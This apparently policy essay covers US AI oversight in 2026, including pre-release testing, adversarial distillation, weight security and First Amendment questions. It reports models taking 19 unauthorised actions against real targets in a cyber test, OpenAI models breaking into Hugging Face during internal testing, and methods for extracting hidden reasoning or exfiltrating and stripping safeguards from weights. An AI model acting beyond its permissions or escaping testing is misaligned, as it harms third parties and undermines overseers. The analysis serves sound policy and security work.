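In August it was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The question matters most for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had worked alongside American testers to try to break Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. The institute often finds things that developers would want to know. Nolan reported that in one set of cybersecurity tests in July, run with internet access on and key safeguards off, it counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

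In September, US officials asked for models to be withheld from British testers. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unsettled whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The request did not end British testing. On December 1 the institute published results for two of OpenAI's newest models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had tested both with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do, so OpenAI must have cooperated. But OpenAI had already released both models, and the results don't show whether the institute had access before launch. Even if the request only delayed the tests until after release, it did harm, because a developer can fix a fault more easily before a billion people are using the product.

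### The testing centre

Keeping the British out matters more because the American centre is small. Its $10 million annual budget has to cover all its work, including testing and standards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's older A100 chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that search cost about $1 million, a tenth of the centre's annual budget, for one kind of test on one family of models. Companies can lend the centre computing power and engineers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have offered such help. Accepting it would make the centre depend on the firms it examines for equipment, as well as for permission to test their models.

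The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. De Mooy cites reports that, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader at the time, so nobody in a secure position could object.

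An informal reporting line doesn't necessarily corrupt test results. Senior officials need those results, and a direct line is quicker than the usual one through Commerce. But outsiders can no longer tell a technical finding from a political one. BIS head Kessler and Anthropic each cited the centre's work to support their side of the dispute over Fable 5, and a published assessment would have shown whether both could be right.

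The NSA, which formally decides which models are covered, has far more money and staff but publishes even less. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive details of every frontier model in federal systems gives foreign spies an attractive target. It noted that the order relies entirely on existing appropriations.

### The request over cryptography research

The government made a similar request about research in early December, when the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and limit anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' models had been finding weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. The companies had told the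 government about these weaknesses themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI answered on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. So they agreed to the part of the request that concerned dangerous details, but did not publicly agree to pause their work.

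Officials had less leverage over this cryptography research than they had over GPT-5.6. A product launch is public, so everyone can see whether a company has waited, but a few researchers can keep using a model to study cryptography without anyone outside noticing. The executive order doesn't help either, because it covers access to models but not what a laboratory discovers with them.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against any slowing of research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a Chinese team can find the same weakness next spring, an American pause deprives defenders of several months of warning without hindering the Chinese team.

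Her argument is stronger against a pause than against secrecy about particular attacks. Replacing a widely used cipher takes years, and publishing a working attack before anyone has a replacement would be reckless. But somebody has to design the replacement and try to break it, which is also cryptography research. The NSA may have wanted only to control who learned of the findings first. The restrictions the companies announced serve that purpose without stopping research.

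### The case for informal control

The best argument for this improvisation is that AI changes faster than the government can write rules. In June, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its highest level of cyber risk. By early September, it had released Astra, its first model to reach that level. A legal threshold based on the June model would have been out of date before an agency finished reviewing public comments on it.

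Past thresholds have become outdated in this way. President Biden's rules and several bills relied on the amount of computation used in training, usually 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A regulator can measure that figure, and a developer knows it in advance. But even De Mooy, a critic of the current system, lists ways around it: developers can structure training to stay under the line, better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and a small amount of further training can make a model much more capable without crossing the line. These problems don't arise when an official can telephone three companies instead.

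Informal requests are also easy to correct. One delayed GPT-5.6 by thirteen days, and OpenAI could expect to add partners within a week. The harm was small if officials had misjudged the danger. The June order to Anthropic, which used formal legal powers, lasted longer and did far more damage.

The system works quickly because so few people are involved, but it depends on their willingness to cooperate. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies seeking to be in the government's "good graces". In 2026 that describes the leading American laboratories fairly well, but not Chinese ones, and it might not describe an American laboratory that has fallen out with the administration and thinks it has nothing left to lose.

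In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. If officials can change the standard at any time, developers can't build safeguards to meet it, and the government loses the main benefit of having a standard, which is that companies build safeguards before anyone asks.

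### What the bills in Congress would change

Three proposals in Congress, none of which had passed by December 4, would replace requests with legal requirements. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require of a company beforehand.

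- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

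Under any of them, officials could examine a model even if its developer objected, and could block its release without having to claim that a Canadian's chat with the model is an export. Developers would benefit too, because they can normally challenge a formal decision under a statute in court, but not a phone call from an official. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and guarantee disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model.

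The unclear criteria are harder to fix. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block a dangerous model without setting a binding standard for a safe one, so a developer might know who would judge its model but not how to pass. Clear criteria would matter even more under the MONITOR Act, because no model could be released without approval. De Mooy's proposals would help with either bill. She wants a maximum period for review, release by default when it expires, written reasons for each decision and an appeal to another authority. Without a deadline, an understaffed regulator could block a model just by not reviewing it.

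Whichever bill passed, Congress would have to pay for expert testers, and the government would have to compete with the laboratories to hire them from the same small group. The SAFE AI Act would require the most of its staff, since evaluators inside a company would watch models during development, not only in the last month. They would be much better placed to notice something like the Hugging Face break-in. The act's liability rule would give developers a reason to be careful even where the evaluators missed something.

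Trahan has argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. Moving the decision from the NSA to Commerce would make it easier for Congress and the press to follow, but wouldn't by itself make it independent. The testing centre is already part of Commerce, and the White House still asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A regulator whose head the president can dismiss at will would face the same pressure, though it could at least cite a statute in response.

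Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would arrive in the middle of 2028, and the government would have to keep relying on requests until then.

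## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Once GPT-5.6 was on general sale, anyone with an account could try to copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale.

### How answers train a second model

The copier starts with its own model, called the student, which can already handle ordinary language. The copier sends the stronger model, called the teacher, many prompts about the skill it wants to copy and saves the replies. It then trains the student to predict those replies, just as developers first train a model to predict ordinary text. With enough examples, the student answers even prompts the teacher never received much as the teacher would.

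A developer has an advantage in distilling its own model because it can see the probability the model computes for every possible next word before choosing one. A student trained on these probabilities also learns which other words the teacher was likely to choose. Most frontier models don't expose the probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so an outsider usually has to train on text alone.

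The most useful text is the reasoning the teacher model writes before it answers, because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Copiers can also use the teacher to clean up training data or grade the student's work, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Developers often distil their own models. Google trained its small Gemma 3 models partly this way, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, distinguishes authorised from "adversarial" distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Both use the same training method, but adversarial distillation is done without permission from the teacher model's owner.

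### What the student learns

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on the reasoning that customers see from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which is usually only a summary. The student's score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 1% to between 12% and 16% on harder competition problems. Gains are easier for a student that starts near zero, so a good model would probably improve less.

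Anthropic ran a more realistic test with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news story by 许, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on the teacher's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by about nine points, but the student was still capable at programming.

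The student's size matters too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with students of different sizes that learned from it. Sizes are in billions of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each word). The tests are AIME and MATH, which cover competition mathematics, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
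| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH, but its score on AIME was nearly two thirds lower than the teacher's. On GPQA it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI adds that distilled models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of facts, and that developers may tune them to do well on particular tests.

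From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation could reduce the compute a laboratory needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. For comparison, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The student also needs a lot of further training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its own successes, which takes chips, well-designed tasks and skilled engineers. Beren (2026), a developer at Zyphra, which also uses distillation, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the big leaps come from this stage. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, posting as natolambert, argues much the same in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks copied answers mainly help a model get started in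 a new field, and that they are contributing less as reinforcement learning grows.

CNAS replies that the stages build on each other. A student with a better start solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't go to this much trouble if it didn't help. That is a fair inference, but we can't work out the size of the benefit from it. To measure that, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if the data were available.

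### The accusations

OpenAI warned Congress on February 12 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three companies that had together exchanged over 16 million prompts and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek just over 150,000.

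The numbers in Anthropic's September threat report were much larger. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Сизов's Ukrainian summary, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026), puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) also names Zhipu and Xiaomi. Almost all of this copying targeted Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

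The size of a campaign affects how much a company could have learned from it. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If DeepSeek's exchanges were average in length, its share was 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for one stage of training R1. Lambert also treated DeepSeek's part as small in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* At the same average length, Alibaba's exchanges would have contained at least 1.4 trillion tokens. Anthropic's case against Alibaba is therefore far more serious than its case against DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most.

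### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic connected the accounts to companies through the accounts' internet addresses, the technical details attached to each request, and the servers used. It says these details led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

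If Anthropic describes the logs accurately, they are good evidence of who was asking. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls. The logs also can't show what a company did with the answers. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's sample was small enough to have been for an experiment.

There is some public evidence of distillation in China. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on papers from 2024 to 2026 in which Chinese researchers, some with military affiliations, explain how they distil leading models. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign of training on Claude's output. That is weaker evidence,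 because a model could have learned to do this from the large amount of Claude's writing now on the internet.

None of this shows that every Chinese lab copies models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* criticizes people in Washington for going from accusing three companies to accusing a whole country. Its writer visited most of the leading Chinese labs, including the three that Anthropic named in February.

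### Catching copiers without blocking customers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so its first defence is to check who its customers are. In February it said it had tightened these checks for accounts in education, security research and startups. The June order showed that such checks are unreliable against people determined to hide their identity.

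The second defence is to look for unusual traffic, such as tens of thousands of nearly identical requests for a careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and are active at the same hours. Any one of those requests would look ordinary by itself. Volume alone is a poor guide, though. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 850 exchanges per account per day, which is more than anybody could type, but a business that uses Claude to answer its customers' emails could easily send as many.

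Providers also hide the model's reasoning and show a summary instead. In October, Anthropic announced new protections for this reasoning. New API accounts can no longer edit the history of a conversation with its latest models, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. New classifiers screen for attempts to extract the reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that the most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started.

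Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that copiers now get 90% to 99% less data. The quotation in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) refers specifically to "reasoning tokens". Copiers can still train on final answers and summaries, and Anthropic's test found that a student model learns a good deal from summaries. The company also can't count what undetected copiers take. The improvement is probably large, but these figures don't show that distillation has fallen by 99%.

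The classifiers also block some honest customers. They wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic's customers send a billion honest requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would block a million of them. Alibaba's accounts sent 3 million requests on their busiest day. Even if the classifiers caught all of those, a quarter of the requests they blocked would be honest, and Anthropic would charge those customers for answers they never got. A stricter filter would catch more copiers but also block more honest requests.

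A provider could instead change the answers so that a student model learns less from them. Allouah and colleagues tested such methods and found that a student that made better use of the same answers scored about 50% higher than the usual tests suggested. The strongest existing defence also took 2.9 times as long to generate an answer. The researchers' own method took 1.6 times as long, which would still be a lot for a company short of chips.

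In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. Blocking copiers also reduces revenue, because they pay for their tokens like other customers, and Anthropic says it has turned away a meaningful amount. A provider that does nothing keeps that income, and copiers who find Claude too difficult to copy can switch to that provider's model, so Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes defences that combine changes to its models' training with detection and enforcement.

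### What the government could add

The easiest step for the government would be to help companies share evidence. A developer sees only the traffic on its own servers, and Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it won't show their prompts to Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. But CNAS says their lawyers have to worry about antitrust law and about the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers. It wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share details such as suspicious network addresses and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies could compare hashes to find out whether they had received the same prompt,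 without showing each other the prompt itself. CNAS also wants the NSA to help identify who is behind suspicious accounts.

This would be useful whether or not answering a prompt counts as an export. Putting a company that copies models on the Entity List would be less useful, because BIS does not treat API access as a controlled item. CNAS acknowledges that American providers might still be free to answer a listed company's prompts. Anthropic already refuses to serve the companies it has accused of copying, but they gained access under other names.

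CNAS therefore proposes an emergency order that would ban Americans from providing AI services to named companies. The government would first impose full financial sanctions on the resellers who supply access, and extend them to the Chinese developers only if the copying continued. Just Security also published a proposal for gradual escalation under existing law. Sanctions could hurt even a company that doesn't care whether Anthropic will sell to it, because banks around the world would avoid doing business with it. But a threat to sanction Alibaba would be harder to believe than a threat to sanction a few resellers, because Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and the administration shelved even the affiliates rule to protect its truce with Beijing.

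So far, the government has mostly issued warnings. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct officials to identify and punish those who copy American models. The next day, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy these models and promising to share information with American companies. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memo as an attempt to keep access to AI, and competition in it, aligned with American interests.

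Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that officials were threatening sanctions by July, but that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters technology could also solve the problem. Zhou reports that by mid-October BIS had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and that David Sacks had suggested companies' own defences might reduce the need for government action. A Senate defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and others distilled from them. The bill would punish copying only by closing a market where Chinese developers had little to lose.

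### Whether copying defeats access controls

Copying answers doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce a frontier model, since Chinese developers still haven't caught up. Their models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. The gap might have been wider without distillation. Anthropic argues that copying strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips. CNAS agrees that chips limit what a copier can do with the answers, but notes that the copier also needs less computing power of its own, because American data centres generate its training data. In late November, Tao cited a CNBC report that restrictions on chips and distillation together could widen the gap through 2027.

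This is reassuring about general ability, but less so about hacking. Epoch AI thinks distillation saves much more compute when the copier wants only one narrow skill, and Anthropic says Zhipu copied the hacking abilities of leading American models. The White House's April memo said distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A control meant to keep one dangerous skill from spreading is therefore more vulnerable to copying than one meant to preserve an overall lead.

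Restricting a new model to a list of trusted partners protects it while outsiders can't query it, but not the older models already on sale. Lambert points out that the best model to learn from is often a smaller one rather than the newest. Even cutting off access completely might not hold Chinese laboratories back for long. Beren expects they would pay Chinese experts to write the training examples instead, which they avoid now because it is slower and much more expensive.

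## Stopping model weights from being stolen or published

A thief who copies Claude's weights gets the whole model, not the weaker imitation that distillation produces. The US government never enforced its only export control written for model weights, and repealed it in November 2026. Closed weights are therefore about as safe as the laboratories make them, and no general federal rule stops an American company from publishing its own model's weights.

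### How quickly a copy can leave

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original file in place, so the owner may never find out, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. The thief can then make more copies for other buyers. Stealing a server is easier to notice because the server is gone, and a smuggler needs another one for each extra buyer.

Copying is also fast. Developers often compress weights to one byte each, and at that size a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer it in a little over 13 minutes, and one a hundred times slower takes about 22 hours.

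To run a stolen model, the thief needs its architecture and suitable software, which a competent laboratory could probably reconstruct if they weren't stolen too. The thief also needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough for a terabyte of weights and a little working space. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, but a hacking team could manage with a few servers. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a thief uses a stolen model, but they probably can't prevent all use by a government.

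A thief could use a stolen model without its safeguards. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) noted that anyone who has the weights can undo the model's safety training. The classifiers that guarded Fable 5 are separate systems, so a thief who took only the model's weights wouldn't have to remove them.

### Classification 4E091

BIS created the control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The control, numbered 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that BIS could adjust. To reach that threshold in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

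A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, unless an exception applied. The main exception, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed firms based in listed allied countries to receive weights without a licence if they kept the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines and was outside China and other arms-embargoed countries.

The rule also applied to weights that a foreign data centre produced with controlled American chips, even after further training. BIS warned cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a company from outside the listed countries train such a model. It told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

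BIS left open-weight models out of its AI diffusion rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. Reddie says the practical reason is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. In July 2024, about six months before the rule, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had also declined to recommend restrictions. It wanted the government to collect evidence about open weights, compare it with set thresholds and change policy if the risks became significant.

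Under the exemption, a developer needed permission to send a closed model to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish it online, where both the bank and the Chinese army could download it. Few developers would have published a model just to avoid applying for permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and publishing the weights gives the model away.

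Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it, but it did not change the regulations themselves. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

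BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the deleted provisions. Commerce still has some power over closed weights because unpublished technology in the United States remains subject to the EAR. For example, a laboratory needs a licence to send its weights to a company on the Entity List, and Commerce can restrict other transfers by letter.

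These powers depend on exporters applying for a licence, which thieves won't do. Even full enforcement of 4E091 would have helped against theft only indirectly, by making foreign firms improve security for the weights they received.

### What it takes to protect weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the think tank RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Each describes the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably stop:

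- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal gangs and the laboratory's own insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations

The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. A laboratory can lose its weights if it is poorly defended against just one of them.

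SL5 is a very demanding standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, describes how to withstand an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A laboratory would disconnect its development network from the internet and keep the weights in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, where only tested and approved code could run. Staff would go through graded vetting, and nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone. The chips would decrypt the weights internally, so someone who took over the surrounding computer still couldn't read them.

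The draft also calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave. At a limit of a million bits a second, copying out a terabyte would take 93 days instead of 13 minutes, so even an attacker who had beaten every other defence would have to go unnoticed for three months.

Limiting outgoing data works much better for a model inside a laboratory than for one on sale. If a provider sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, it sends four terabytes of text, four times the size of the weights. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would also allow a thief to copy the weights out in six hours. Serving customers from more sites would allow a lower limit at each, but there would be more copies of the weights to guard. The draft's isolated network is for development, training and internal use, and Thiergart said in her talk that it was an open question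 whether a laboratory could keep running models for customers at SL5.

Laboratories can't meet some of the requirements alone. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. Changing that takes years of design work. Staffing is also difficult because many of the industry's engineers are not American citizens, and Thiergart considers the government's clearance process too slow. The task force behind the draft hopes that by 2028 or 2029 a laboratory will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

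### How well laboratories protect them

Outsiders can only estimate how secure the laboratories are. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and others much further behind. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. Both could be right if companies had started but not finished SL3, but neither estimate was based on published inspections. On either estimate, a state agency that made stealing weights a priority would probably have succeeded.

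Security may have improved since then, but the companies' promises are hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for measurable security thresholds. The developer had promised that if its models showed certain dangerous abilities, it would make theft "extremely difficult", a standard an auditor cannot measure. Other developers have made no public commitments on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

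That report also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief could copy the weights without being noticed, and a laboratory that discovered a theft might not announce it. Insiders have taken other secrets. Thiergart recalled a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about the company's chip designs.

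Know-how like this is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a laboratory can isolate its weights as a single digital object, but its methods also exist in documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A rival with plenty of chips may also gain more from a better training method than from a model that will be out of date in six months.

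IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, so defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one in 2027. The attacker could also be the laboratory's own model. Thiergart wants companies to treat their models as a new kind of insider threat. This idea seemed less speculative after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

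The government could help laboratories defend against the most serious attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring foreign states from theft or sabotage as the most important step. The paper also recommends that agencies share classified warnings with laboratories, and that public money fund protections no company could justify commercially. Several of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to laboratories, and the paper discloses that they could profit from its advice. But the case for a national strategy doesn't depend on trusting them, because a company can't threaten a foreign government with retaliation. Thiergart suggested rewarding laboratories that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions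 from building regulations.

### Publishing weights

A thief may keep stolen weights secret, because they are worth more that way. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them, and nobody can recall the copies. A website can delete the file it hosts, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it elsewhere. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, copies on other people's computers would have kept working after the June shutdown.

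People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Tech Brew suggested this as one reason the White House left open-weight models out of its August testing framework, since reviewing the safeguards would achieve little. But testers could still measure what a model can do without safeguards, which is a more useful test for a model that can't be recalled once it is published. Officials told the industry in August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

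Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is the time just before release. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented, and the answer depends on whom it binds. The government would have to police millions of computers to stop Americans from downloading models, but it would have to watch only a few companies to stop the release of new American frontier weights. Foreign developers could still publish theirs.

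Commerce would first have to change its export regulations, which exclude published software and technology. It already controls some encryption software even after publication, and since 2020 it has done the same for certain computer files for making gun parts. It could write a similar rule for model weights.

A developer could then challenge the exception in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. One relevant ruling, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The developer could also argue that publishing weights is speech, as programmers argued about encryption code in the 1990s.

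### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government used to classify strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls in a way officials could decrypt, but few people wanted one. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls. Cody says this happened because officials realised nobody could contain published mathematics.

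The controls also faced legal challenges. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges agreed that the code was speech and held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they spoke. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

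In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that code can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

### Whether model weights are speech

People can write and read source code, but nobody learns an idea by reading a trillion model weights. Rozenshtein (2024) relies on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describing weights as mainly instructions for a machine. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they would still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint.

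An essay in Lawfare argues that because developers build language models out of human expression, the models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech", which courts protect most strictly. The essay concedes that this is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that no human is telling another human anything when ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, but that a law about weights or outputs could still be unconstitutional in some cases.

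Rozenshtein's view seems stronger for a rule about hacking. The government would be restricting what a file can do, as in the DVD case, and would have to show that the rule served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule against models whose political answers officials disliked would be far harder to defend.

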